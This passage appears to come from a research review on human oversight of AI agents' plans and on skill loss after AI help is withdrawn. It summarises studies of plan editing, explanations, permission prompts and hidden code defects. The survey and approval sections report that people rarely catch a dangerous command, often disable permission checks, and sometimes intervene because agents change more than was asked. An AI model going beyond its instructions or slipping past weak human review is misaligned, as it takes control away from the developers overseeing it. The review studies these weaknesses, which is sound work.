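People who had more often used language models or automatic assistants trusted the agent more, but they were no better at telling good plans from bad ones (correlations of about 0.05). Those with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had carried out the errand correctly (a correlation of −0.20).

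### Editing the plan and watching it run

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits lowered the average quality of the three perfect plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The television repair plan, which was already flawed, also got slightly worse. Only the currency plan improved, from 2.0 to about 2.35. Even so, just 10% to 13% of the people who could edit it ended up with both transactions completed.

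Participants often changed plans they should have left alone and missed the one change that the currency plan needed. This doesn't show that people are bad at editing in general, because a perfect plan can't get a higher rating, so any edit that affected its rating had to lower it. The damage may have been a little greater than these averages suggest, because the researchers excluded four people as outliers for producing more than three poor plans each.

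Editing affected the results as well as the ratings. The alarm errand succeeded 95% of the time when nobody could intervene, and 75% when people could edit the plan but not oversee its execution.

Overseeing the execution significantly raised the success rate in one errand, the trip to Japan, from about 5% to 23%. People could see which itinerary the agent had picked and compare it with the request, though most still let the agent go ahead with the wrong one. In the currency errand, people who could oversee the execution but not edit the plan never succeeded. Once the agent was running, they could change an action but couldn't add the missing step.

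He and colleagues suggest showing the agent's predicted action next to each step while people can still edit the plan. A user would then see that "Conduct foreign exchange transactions" leads to a single purchase of euros. This would make the fault easy to see, but only if the agent later does what it predicted. Even with perfect plans, the agent failed in 235 of 717 cases, mostly because it filled in a detail wrongly or couldn't come up with a valid action.

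Participants who took part in planning also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plan. Lower confidence might have been useful if the difference had been larger for flawed plans, but involvement in planning did not improve calibrated trust in any of the six errands and significantly reduced it in the alarm errand.

### Explanations that include the verdict

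Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested explanations on a task with exact rules, in which a robot with two grippers has to carry balls to particular rooms. Thirty people each judged eight plans, two from each of four planners, and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones.

One of the four planners was a conventional planner and was always right. The other three were versions of a planner based on the language model GPT-4o, and each gave one right plan and one wrong one. The first version gave only the plan, and the second added an explanation. The third let people choose one of two steps, and the model then rewrote the plan from there.

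Participants correctly judged an average of 1.52 of the two plans with the plan alone and 1.76 with an explanation. The improvement was statistically significant and amounts to about seven more correct judgements across the whole sample.

However, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and stated in each one whether the plan was right. For example, participants read that a plan was wrong because the robot had failed to move a ball from room 4 to room 1. They read this before accepting or rejecting the plan, whereas with the basic version they had to decide before learning the answer. The improvement therefore shows that people mostly believe a correct verdict, but not that an explanation helps them reach one. Even when told the answer, participants got about one judgement in eight wrong.

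A checking program such as VAL could produce similar explanations for any task with a formal description, but a system with such a checker could reject a flawed plan before anyone saw it. Users need more help when no checker exists and the agent explains its own plan, because a model that omits a necessary step from the plan may also fail to mention it in the explanation.

Letting people request a revision did not improve their judgement. They averaged 1.38 correct judgements, lower than with the plan alone, and their trust after the revision was 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the basic version. Neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected and examine it less carefully. The same model wrote the revision, so it was not necessarily better. The study is too small to confirm that people examine revised plans less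 carefully, but the possibility matters because current agents let users request as many revisions as they like.

### Arguments for and against

An agent that can't reliably judge whether its plan is right could still give reasons for and against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with answers to questions from a hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, not with plans. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

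Five groups of 25 people took part, and each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text that the model produces before it answers, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw arguments for the answer, written afterwards by a different model, and the fifth saw that model's arguments both for and against it.

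Palod and colleagues defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
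| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. They also accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. The one-sided arguments raised acceptance of both, but much more for right answers. The group given no explanation did worst on the researchers' own measure of false trust.

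The differences for wrong answers are also small. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements, which could easily be due to chance.

Showing both sides may be less useful when an adviser is usually right. In this study, people who saw the trace and people who saw both sides each judged 60.4% of answers correctly. If the same acceptance rates held for a model that was right 95% of the time, people would judge about 74% of its answers correctly with the trace and 67% with both sides, because the objections would lead them to reject more of the correct answers.

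The effect also seemed to depend on how much people knew. Among those who thought they could solve a problem given time, 64% of judgements were correct with both sides and 47% with no explanation. Among those who said they knew the answer at once, 62% were correct with both sides and 80% with no explanation. These subgroups were small, but the pattern is plausible, since a person who knows the answer doesn't need an argument and could be misled by one.

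Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations worked. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, even though the model that wrote the argument had played no part in producing the answer. They rated the reasoning trace helpful for this in about 57% of cases.

Nobody in this study judged a plan. An objection to a plan could be more useful than an objection to an exam answer, because it could point to something the user can check. For example, a user told that the currency plan had two transactions in one step could confirm it by looking at the list.

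### Planning with current agents

By June 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that would take a person hours and work through obstacles on their own, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Anthropic, an AI company, analyzed about 400,000 sessions that took place between October 2025 and April 2026 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Each user instruction led to an average of about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100.

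Anthropic used a language model to classify the decisions in each session. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. These users therefore contributed much of the plan, unlike He and colleagues' participants, who received a complete plan for someone else's errand. The percentages are approximate because it can be hard to tell from a transcript whether a user chose an approach or just went along with it.

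Many coding tools, including Claude Code and Cursor, now have a plan mode, in which the user and the agent agree on a plan before the agent starts work. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) explains why one company added a plan mode to its own tool. The agent used to start editing files and running commands as soon as it received a request. In plan mode, users can change or reject the plan first.

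In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a plan mode for Microsoft Excel and compared it with an ordinary agent. The planning agent could read the workbook but not change it. It asked about anything unclear, then wrote a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. Users could edit the steps directly, or run the first few and look at the result before continuing.

The 24 participants used both versions for open-ended spreadsheet tasks. With plan mode, they spent less effort on corrections afterwards because they had given more information at the start by answering the agent's questions. They preferred plan mode, but the workbooks were about as good without it. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the benefits came mostly from the questions and the interface. They did not set out to test whether people would notice a bad plan, so their results don't conflict with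 those of He and colleagues.

An agent that asks questions before planning could prevent some errors that people would miss when reviewing the finished plan. A person reading a household budget may not notice that it assumes one income, but will probably answer correctly if the agent asks how many people in the household earn money.

Professional developers have other ways to find gaps in a plan before the work starts. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes how some developers have several agents work on the plan, then look at where the agents disagree. This would not reveal a false assumption that all the agents share. Other developers give the agent an example of the result they want. Developers also keep the plan in view during the work, because agents can lose track of the original aim.

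Some teams save agent plans alongside the code. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined these plans in open-source projects and found that they most often listed the steps, the files involved and how to test the result. Researchers do not yet know whether projects that save plans do better. One proposed test would compare how often developers later undo changes made with and without a plan, accounting for each change's author and size.

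### Approving a plan and approving a command

Even after a user approves a plan, an agent may prompt them for permission before each command or file change. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The gap suggests that people read plans more closely, but it doesn't measure how well they judge them. A user may reject a sound plan because reading it gave them a better idea, or approve a faulty one because it looks complete. Most permission prompts are for safe, routine commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

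Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people notice a dangerous command. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment, and at one point a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is what we would expect from the cost-benefit account of the maze results, since each safe prompt gives people another reason to think checking is a waste of time.

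The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer with real data at risk. But Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Anthropic used these results to support a product change. In the new default setting, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look harmful. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. This comparison doesn't include safe commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, so users also need to know how often it blocks harmless actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

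Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Fewer gave the agent a high degree of independence in planning (34%) than in any other activity; for testing, the figure was 53%. Developers who gave agents more independence in planning also approved actions without close review more often, for all seven types of action in the survey, so they were not compensating for having less control over planning by reviewing actions more closely.

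Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly more careful when approving its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more problems and approve more actions. All these figures come from developers' own reports of their habits.

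The survey also asked when an agent should stop and check with the developer. Most respondents wanted a check before changes to critical or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). Developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for were more likely to want a check whenever it departed from the plan (59%, compared with 34% of the others). Pausing when the agent departs from the plan gives the developer a specific difference to judge, unlike another request to approve a command.

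Agents that operate a web browser raise the same issues outside programming. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes one called Magentic-UI. A person using it to buy museum tickets can change the plan so that the agent uses the museum's own website, take over the browser if the agent gets stuck, and approve the payment. Users also need to know what the agent has done so far. In a study with 12 participants, people found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with a redesigned record of the agent's actions.

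### When nothing looks wrong

People may approve a plan, watch the work and still accept a faulty result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this final acceptance stage with 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but broke one of the written requirements in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

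They readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find the problem, but they probably spent some of it on the fix.

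A recent failure may have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, users of an agent that seldom fails visibly would get this increase in alertness less often.

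Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The trend was statistically significant, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, just as it had not helped He and colleagues' participants judge plans.

Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions also found that users who seemed to know more about the task succeeded more often. Sessions with users rated as novices ended in a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The ratings may exaggerate the link between expertise and success. The model judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected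 the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a user can look less expert just because the session is going badly.

Long-term users seem to supervise agents differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which experienced users more often let the agent work without asking for approval but also interrupted it more often. They may have learned to focus on moments when something looks odd. That works for visible failures, but in the coding experiment the hidden defects came with a passed check, so people had no reason to interrupt.

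People's reports of the failures they have experienced can also mislead researchers. In the user study in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who reported experiencing a particular kind of agent failure rated it as more noticeable than people who did not. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but the difference could also arise because people who had missed the failure would have reported never experiencing it.

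## After the adviser is gone: what people can still do alone

A coding agent may be unavailable during an outage, or a company may ban it from confidential work. The person who used to approve its plans then has to do the work alone. They may never have learned how, they may be out of practice, or the agent may have stopped partway through a task. Each of these problems requires a different comparison.

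People may never learn a skill if the system does the work while they are supposed to be learning. To measure this, researchers can teach one group with the system and a similar group without it, then test both alone:

skill not learned = score of people who learned without the system − score of people who learned with it.

A study needs to compare people who used the system with a group that practised without it, not just with their own earlier scores, because beginners usually improve with any practice. A rise from 20 to 50 points with the system is not evidence that it helped if the group without it reaches 60.

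People who already have a skill can lose it if they stop practising. Here the natural comparison is with the same people before they had the system, but other things may have changed in the meantime. Suppose cooks are 4 minutes late per evening before they get a planner, and 9 minutes late when it breaks down a year later. Over the same year, cooks who never had a planner go from 4 minutes to 6 because the restaurant has become busier. Only 3 of the 5 extra minutes then point to lost skill:

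(9 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 3.

A sudden failure can also disrupt people who have lost no skill, because they may not know which steps the system had finished or what it would have done next. Researchers can isolate this effect by comparing them with people who had the same help but knew when it would end. The disruption should also pass within a few tasks, whereas a missing skill has to be learned.

### A kitchen that loses its chef

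In the study closest to planning, *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) gave people short written rules for running a virtual kitchen. The goal was to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. For each burger, workers had to chop, cook and plate the meat, in that order. The three workers differed in speed, and players learned how long a worker took on a task only by assigning it.

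| Steps needed | Chop | Cook | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The researchers extracted the rules as follows.

1. They recorded every choice that 355 people made while playing without advice.
2. They trained a neural network to play well by trial and error. From its play, they estimated the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s and playing well from then on. Here a higher value means fewer steps to the end of the game.
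3. They went back to the recorded games, concentrating on the slowest quarter of players, and calculated how the values would change if players had followed a given rule wherever it applied.
4. They merged rules that gave the same task to the same worker, so that players would read "Server should cook twice" instead of a separate instruction for each burger. They then chose the rule with the highest score.

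In symbols, the score of a rule is the average over recorded games of

Q(s₁, b₁) + Q(s₂, b₂) + … ,

where b is the rule's action if the rule applies and the player's own action if it doesn't. Suppose a player left the server idle in a situation where 20 more steps were needed, and having the server cook would have reduced this to 17. The rule gets credit for 3 steps. It gets none for changing a choice that made no difference.

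This calculation assumes that people play well after following the rule, but in chess they often don't. The researchers therefore tested the rules on 2,328 new players, randomly assigning each to see the extracted rule, the rule that earlier players had voted most useful, a rule based on the network's most frequent actions, or no rule.

Of these players, 1,317 had all three workers throughout. Those who saw the extracted rule, "Chef should never plate", took an average of 22.5 steps in their last round, where the minimum was 20. In this group, 35% finished in 20 steps, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

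For the other 1,011 players, the chef left after two rounds. They had just learned to keep the server from cooking, but the best solution now required the server to cook two of the four burgers.

| Rule after the chef left | Where it came from | Part of the best solution? | Players with the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | Under 1% |
| Server should cook twice | Extracted from the values | Yes | 19% |
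| Server should cook once | Earlier players' votes | No | Under 1% |
| Sous-chef should plate twice | The network's frequent actions | Yes | Under 1% |

Players with the extracted rule did as well in their first round without the chef as players with no rule did in their fourth. The rule about plating was also correct, but it made players slower than having no rule. It was about the end of the game, and players still had to work out the cooking, which was causing the delay.

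Many players rejected the extracted rule at first. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds, though the earlier players' rule remained more popular. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, quotes a player who ignored the rule because it "seemed counter intuitive", then tried it after running into trouble and did better.

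In a follow-up with 1,496 players, Bastani and colleagues paid some of them to follow the rule for two rounds. Compliance was still 18% higher two rounds after the payments stopped, but these players saved only 0.4 steps. Following the rule did little for players who hadn't worked out how to arrange the rest of the kitchen around it.

Players with the extracted rule also adopted parts of the best solution that nobody had told them, such as having the server chop once. The researchers see this as evidence of learning beyond the rule, but some of it may follow from the rule itself, since a server who is busy cooking leaves other jobs to the sous-chef. Taking the rule away would have been a better test, but it stayed on the screen until the end. The experiment therefore shows only how people cope with losing a worker while they still have advice, whereas the last round of the meal-label game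 showed how they cope without it.

### Practice with GPT-4, then an exam

Two of the kitchen researchers also worked on a school experiment that did remove the adviser, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly a thousand high school students in three grades took part. Some practised mathematics with a plain chat version of GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of full answers, and the rest without AI. All of them then took an exam without help.

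| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The tutor prevented most of the harm, but its large advantage during practice didn't carry over to the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions were working. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI, even high achievers, were also too optimistic about how much they were learning.

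The hints may not fully explain the better result. The tutor's instructions also contained the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so it was less likely to mislead students than the plain version.

The comparison with students who never had AI suggests that students who used the plain assistant learned less, but they might also have done badly because they had got used to having help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating these two explanations. In three experiments, adults solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar that disappeared without warning before the last three problems.

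| Last three problems solved | People analysed | After using AI | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could reach three by asking the AI. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment used a test before the practice instead, and the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6.

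In that experiment, the group without AI also lost a sidebar, so a change in the screen layout can't explain the remaining gap. But their sidebar held only worked solutions they had already seen, so they lost much less than people whose sidebar had answered every question. A group that knew when the AI would disappear would have helped show how much of the gap came from surprise.

People who had used AI had missed the chance to practise the harder problems, and some may have lost patience, but they are unlikely to have forgotten fractions in a session of about 15 minutes. In the first and third experiments, they skipped significantly more problems afterwards than people who hadn't used AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make ordinary work feel slow. Participants in the fraction experiments also had no financial reason to persist, because their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

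These tests came immediately after the AI disappeared, so the effect might have worn off by the next day. ScienceAlert describes an experiment by André Barcaui in which half of 120 university students could use ChatGPT for an assignment about AI, and all 120 took a surprise test 45 days later. Students who had used ChatGPT averaged 5.75 out of 10, compared with 6.85 for the others. The disruption of losing the AI would have passed by then, so this is better evidence that the ChatGPT users had learned less in the first place.

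### Experienced doctors and a detection aid

None of those experiments tests whether experts lose skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can become cancerous. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

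Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021, then randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without it, The Hospitalist reports. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the colonoscopies, according to Becker's ASC Review's *AI use in colonoscopy may reduce clinician skills*.

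Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

The main objection is that no group of doctors went without AI over the same period. A change in workload, staff or patients could have lowered the detection rate. If the rate had also fallen by 4 points at similar clinics without AI, for example, only 2 of the 6 points could be attributed to the AI. The random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it began only after the AI arrived and can't make the patients seen before and after comparable.

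The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over as in younger people, and 1.78 times as high in men as in women. But age and sex don't seem to explain the fall. The odds ratio for the period after the AI arrived is about 0.73 from the raw percentages and 0.69 after the researchers' adjustment, a slightly larger drop. Differences they didn't measure could still matter. With 19 doctors, a few doing unusually badly for three months could also have lowered the average.

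Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability to recognise an adenoma. Scientific American quotes the researchers' suggestion that continuous exposure can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. That would be a change in effort, which might recover quickly if a clinic stopped using the system, whereas lost skill would require retraining. A study could distinguish lost effort from lost skill by following the same doctors for several months after the AI was gone.

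Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies need to confirm the finding. In earlier trials, doctors found more adenomas during colonoscopies with AI than without it, but Mori says that using AI may have made those doctors worse at working unaided, HealthDay reports. If so, the trials overstated how useful the AI was, because they compared it with doctors who were below their normal standard.

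### Learning to program with an assistant

Programming involves both learning and long sequences of work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library (a set of ready-made code) for running several jobs at once. None had used it before. Half could use an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

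The AI group scored 17% lower (a difference of 0.74 standard deviations) and wasn't significantly faster. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which the researchers think is how they learned. The researchers also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | Average quiz score | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
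| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 24% | 31 |

The group at the top of the table and the group that had the AI write everything both let it produce the code, but their scores differed by 47 percentage points. The top group's questions afterwards may explain the gap, but so may ability or interest, because people chose how to use the assistant. Each pattern also had only about four people on average.

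An adviser can leave behind finished work as well as skills. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards both groups answered questions about their code and then added features to it, with only the chatbot to help.

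Agent users had built better websites than chatbot users but understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They still did about as well as the chatbot users at adding features. Balepur and colleagues' explanation is that the agent users had better code to start from but found it harder to work with. When the researchers compared people whose first versions were equally good, the chatbot users did better at adding features. That comparison is less reliable than the original randomized one, because an agent user and a chatbot user with equally good first versions probably differ in ability.

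The result matters for plans too. A cook who loses a planner halfway through a good plan may still finish on time, even if they could not have made that plan themselves. The next evening, with new orders and no plan to follow, the same cook could struggle.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning but cover few people, while records of AI use cover many people but don't show what they can do alone. Programming contests that ban AI partly solve this problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that doesn't enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. For most of them, a pattern in their practice records that the study associates with AI use correlated with slower skill growth.

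The study found no such link among people who had also taken part in two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newer users who had reached the collegiate contest, those who moved further towards the pattern tended to do better without AI. This may mean that strong programmers use AI to practise more effectively. But people who let AI replace their practice would seldom qualify, so those who reach the contest are mainly people whom AI didn't hurt. Their results therefore don't show that the same habits are safe for beginners.

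### Help that leaves something to do

The harm seems to depend on how much of the work the help replaces. In the second fraction experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. However, people who had access to the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that never had access. Neither group used AI, so the difference suggests that those who chose not to use it were more able or more determined to begin with. The same could be true of people who asked for hints rather than answers.

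Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to influence this choice by charging points for help. Their 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order, earning one point for each solved puzzle. During the middle part of the session, one group could find out where an object belonged for 0.1 points, another for 0.18 points, and a third had no help. The group charged 0.1 points made about twice as many requests as the group charged 0.18, but requests varied so much between people that even this difference could be due to chance.

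All three groups were equally accurate when they later worked without help, so measuring only accuracy would have missed a loss of speed. The group that had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help and 87 for those who had to pay more for it.

Participants who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help also improved more. Once Wu and colleagues controlled for this share and for people's initial ability, the number of requests made no detectable difference. However, the two measures overlap because someone who never asks spends 100% of the time working alone, and the analysis may not have fully separated them. Motivation could also lead people both to wait longer before asking and to learn more.

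Stronger evidence comes from studies in which researchers decided what kind of help people got, such as the school experiment and the 12-week chess course. Students in the chess course improved less if they could ask for the best move. The course had 216 chess club members, about half of them 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. INSEAD Knowledge reports that students who could ask for moves knew they were relying on the help too much, but used it more and more as the course went on. Warning people about overreliance may therefore do little if they can always get the answer easily.

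It also matters when people look at the AI's analysis. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, by Riedl and Bogert, studied 52,000 players on a chess website. Players who looked at AI feedback after a failure did better later, while feedback after a success was associated with worse results. Yet players were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success. This is a rare case of later improvement with AI in a large group of people, and the feedback came after they had made their own decisions. It suggests that a planner could teach people more by reviewing their past decisions than by directing their current ones, though these players chose for themselves when to ask for feedback.

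### A wrong reason can outlast the advice

When a faulty adviser is gone, its bad recommendations stop, but people may still believe its explanations. For example, a cook who learned from a planner that soup takes only 1 minute to cook may keep serving it late without the planner.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified buildings by architectural style with help from an AI that gave written explanations. Incorrect explanations made people worse at the task, both while they worked with the AI and afterwards, when they worked alone.

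A few errors may do less damage. Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict an AI's decisions from graphs, with highlighting on the part that had supposedly determined each decision. People did worse when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct. The result for 85% was inconclusive. The highlighting remained during the final test, so the experiment measured how well people understood the AI, not what they could do without it. But the finding fits the Connect 4 result, in which learners did about as well when about 14% of the retrieved explanations were wrong.

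Participants in both newer experiments made one judgement at a time. In a plan, a single false belief, such as a wrong cooking time for the soup, can affect many later decisions. But a cook who serves the soup late may discover the mistake, whereas someone who mislabels a building may never hear about it.

### Losing the planner partway through

Most of the direct evidence on withdrawal comes from tasks in which one answer doesn't change the next problem.

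| Task | Sequence or single judgements | Tested without the adviser? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual kitchen | Sequence | No, the rule stayed |
| School mathematics, fractions and reading | Separate problems | Yes |
| Looking for adenomas | Mostly single judgements | Yes |
| New programming library | Sequence while learning, separate questions in the quiz | Yes |
| Extending a website | Sequence | Yes, apart from help with syntax |
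| Ordering puzzles | Linked choices within each puzzle | Yes |
| Chess training | Sequence | Yes |
| Architectural styles | Single judgements | Yes |

A person who loses a planner in the middle of a plan has to continue from wherever it left them, unlike a student who loses GPT-4 between two fraction problems and can start the next one afresh. After an AI had shown chess players the best move, they made more mistakes on the moves that followed, even though the AI's move had put them in a good position.

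The cook who believes that soup needs constant stirring would have the same problem if the planner recommended starting the soup and then broke down. The recommendation would be correct, but this cook would do better without it, by finishing the salad first.

An experiment could test this by stopping a planner at a random step and comparing its users with people who take over the kitchen at the same point without having had any advice. If the planner's users did worse, the planner would have left them less able to continue. The planner could also give some users the reason for each step, such as "start the soup now, because it cooks unattended while you make the salad". A cook who had read that reason before the advice stopped would know to spend the next four minutes on the salad.
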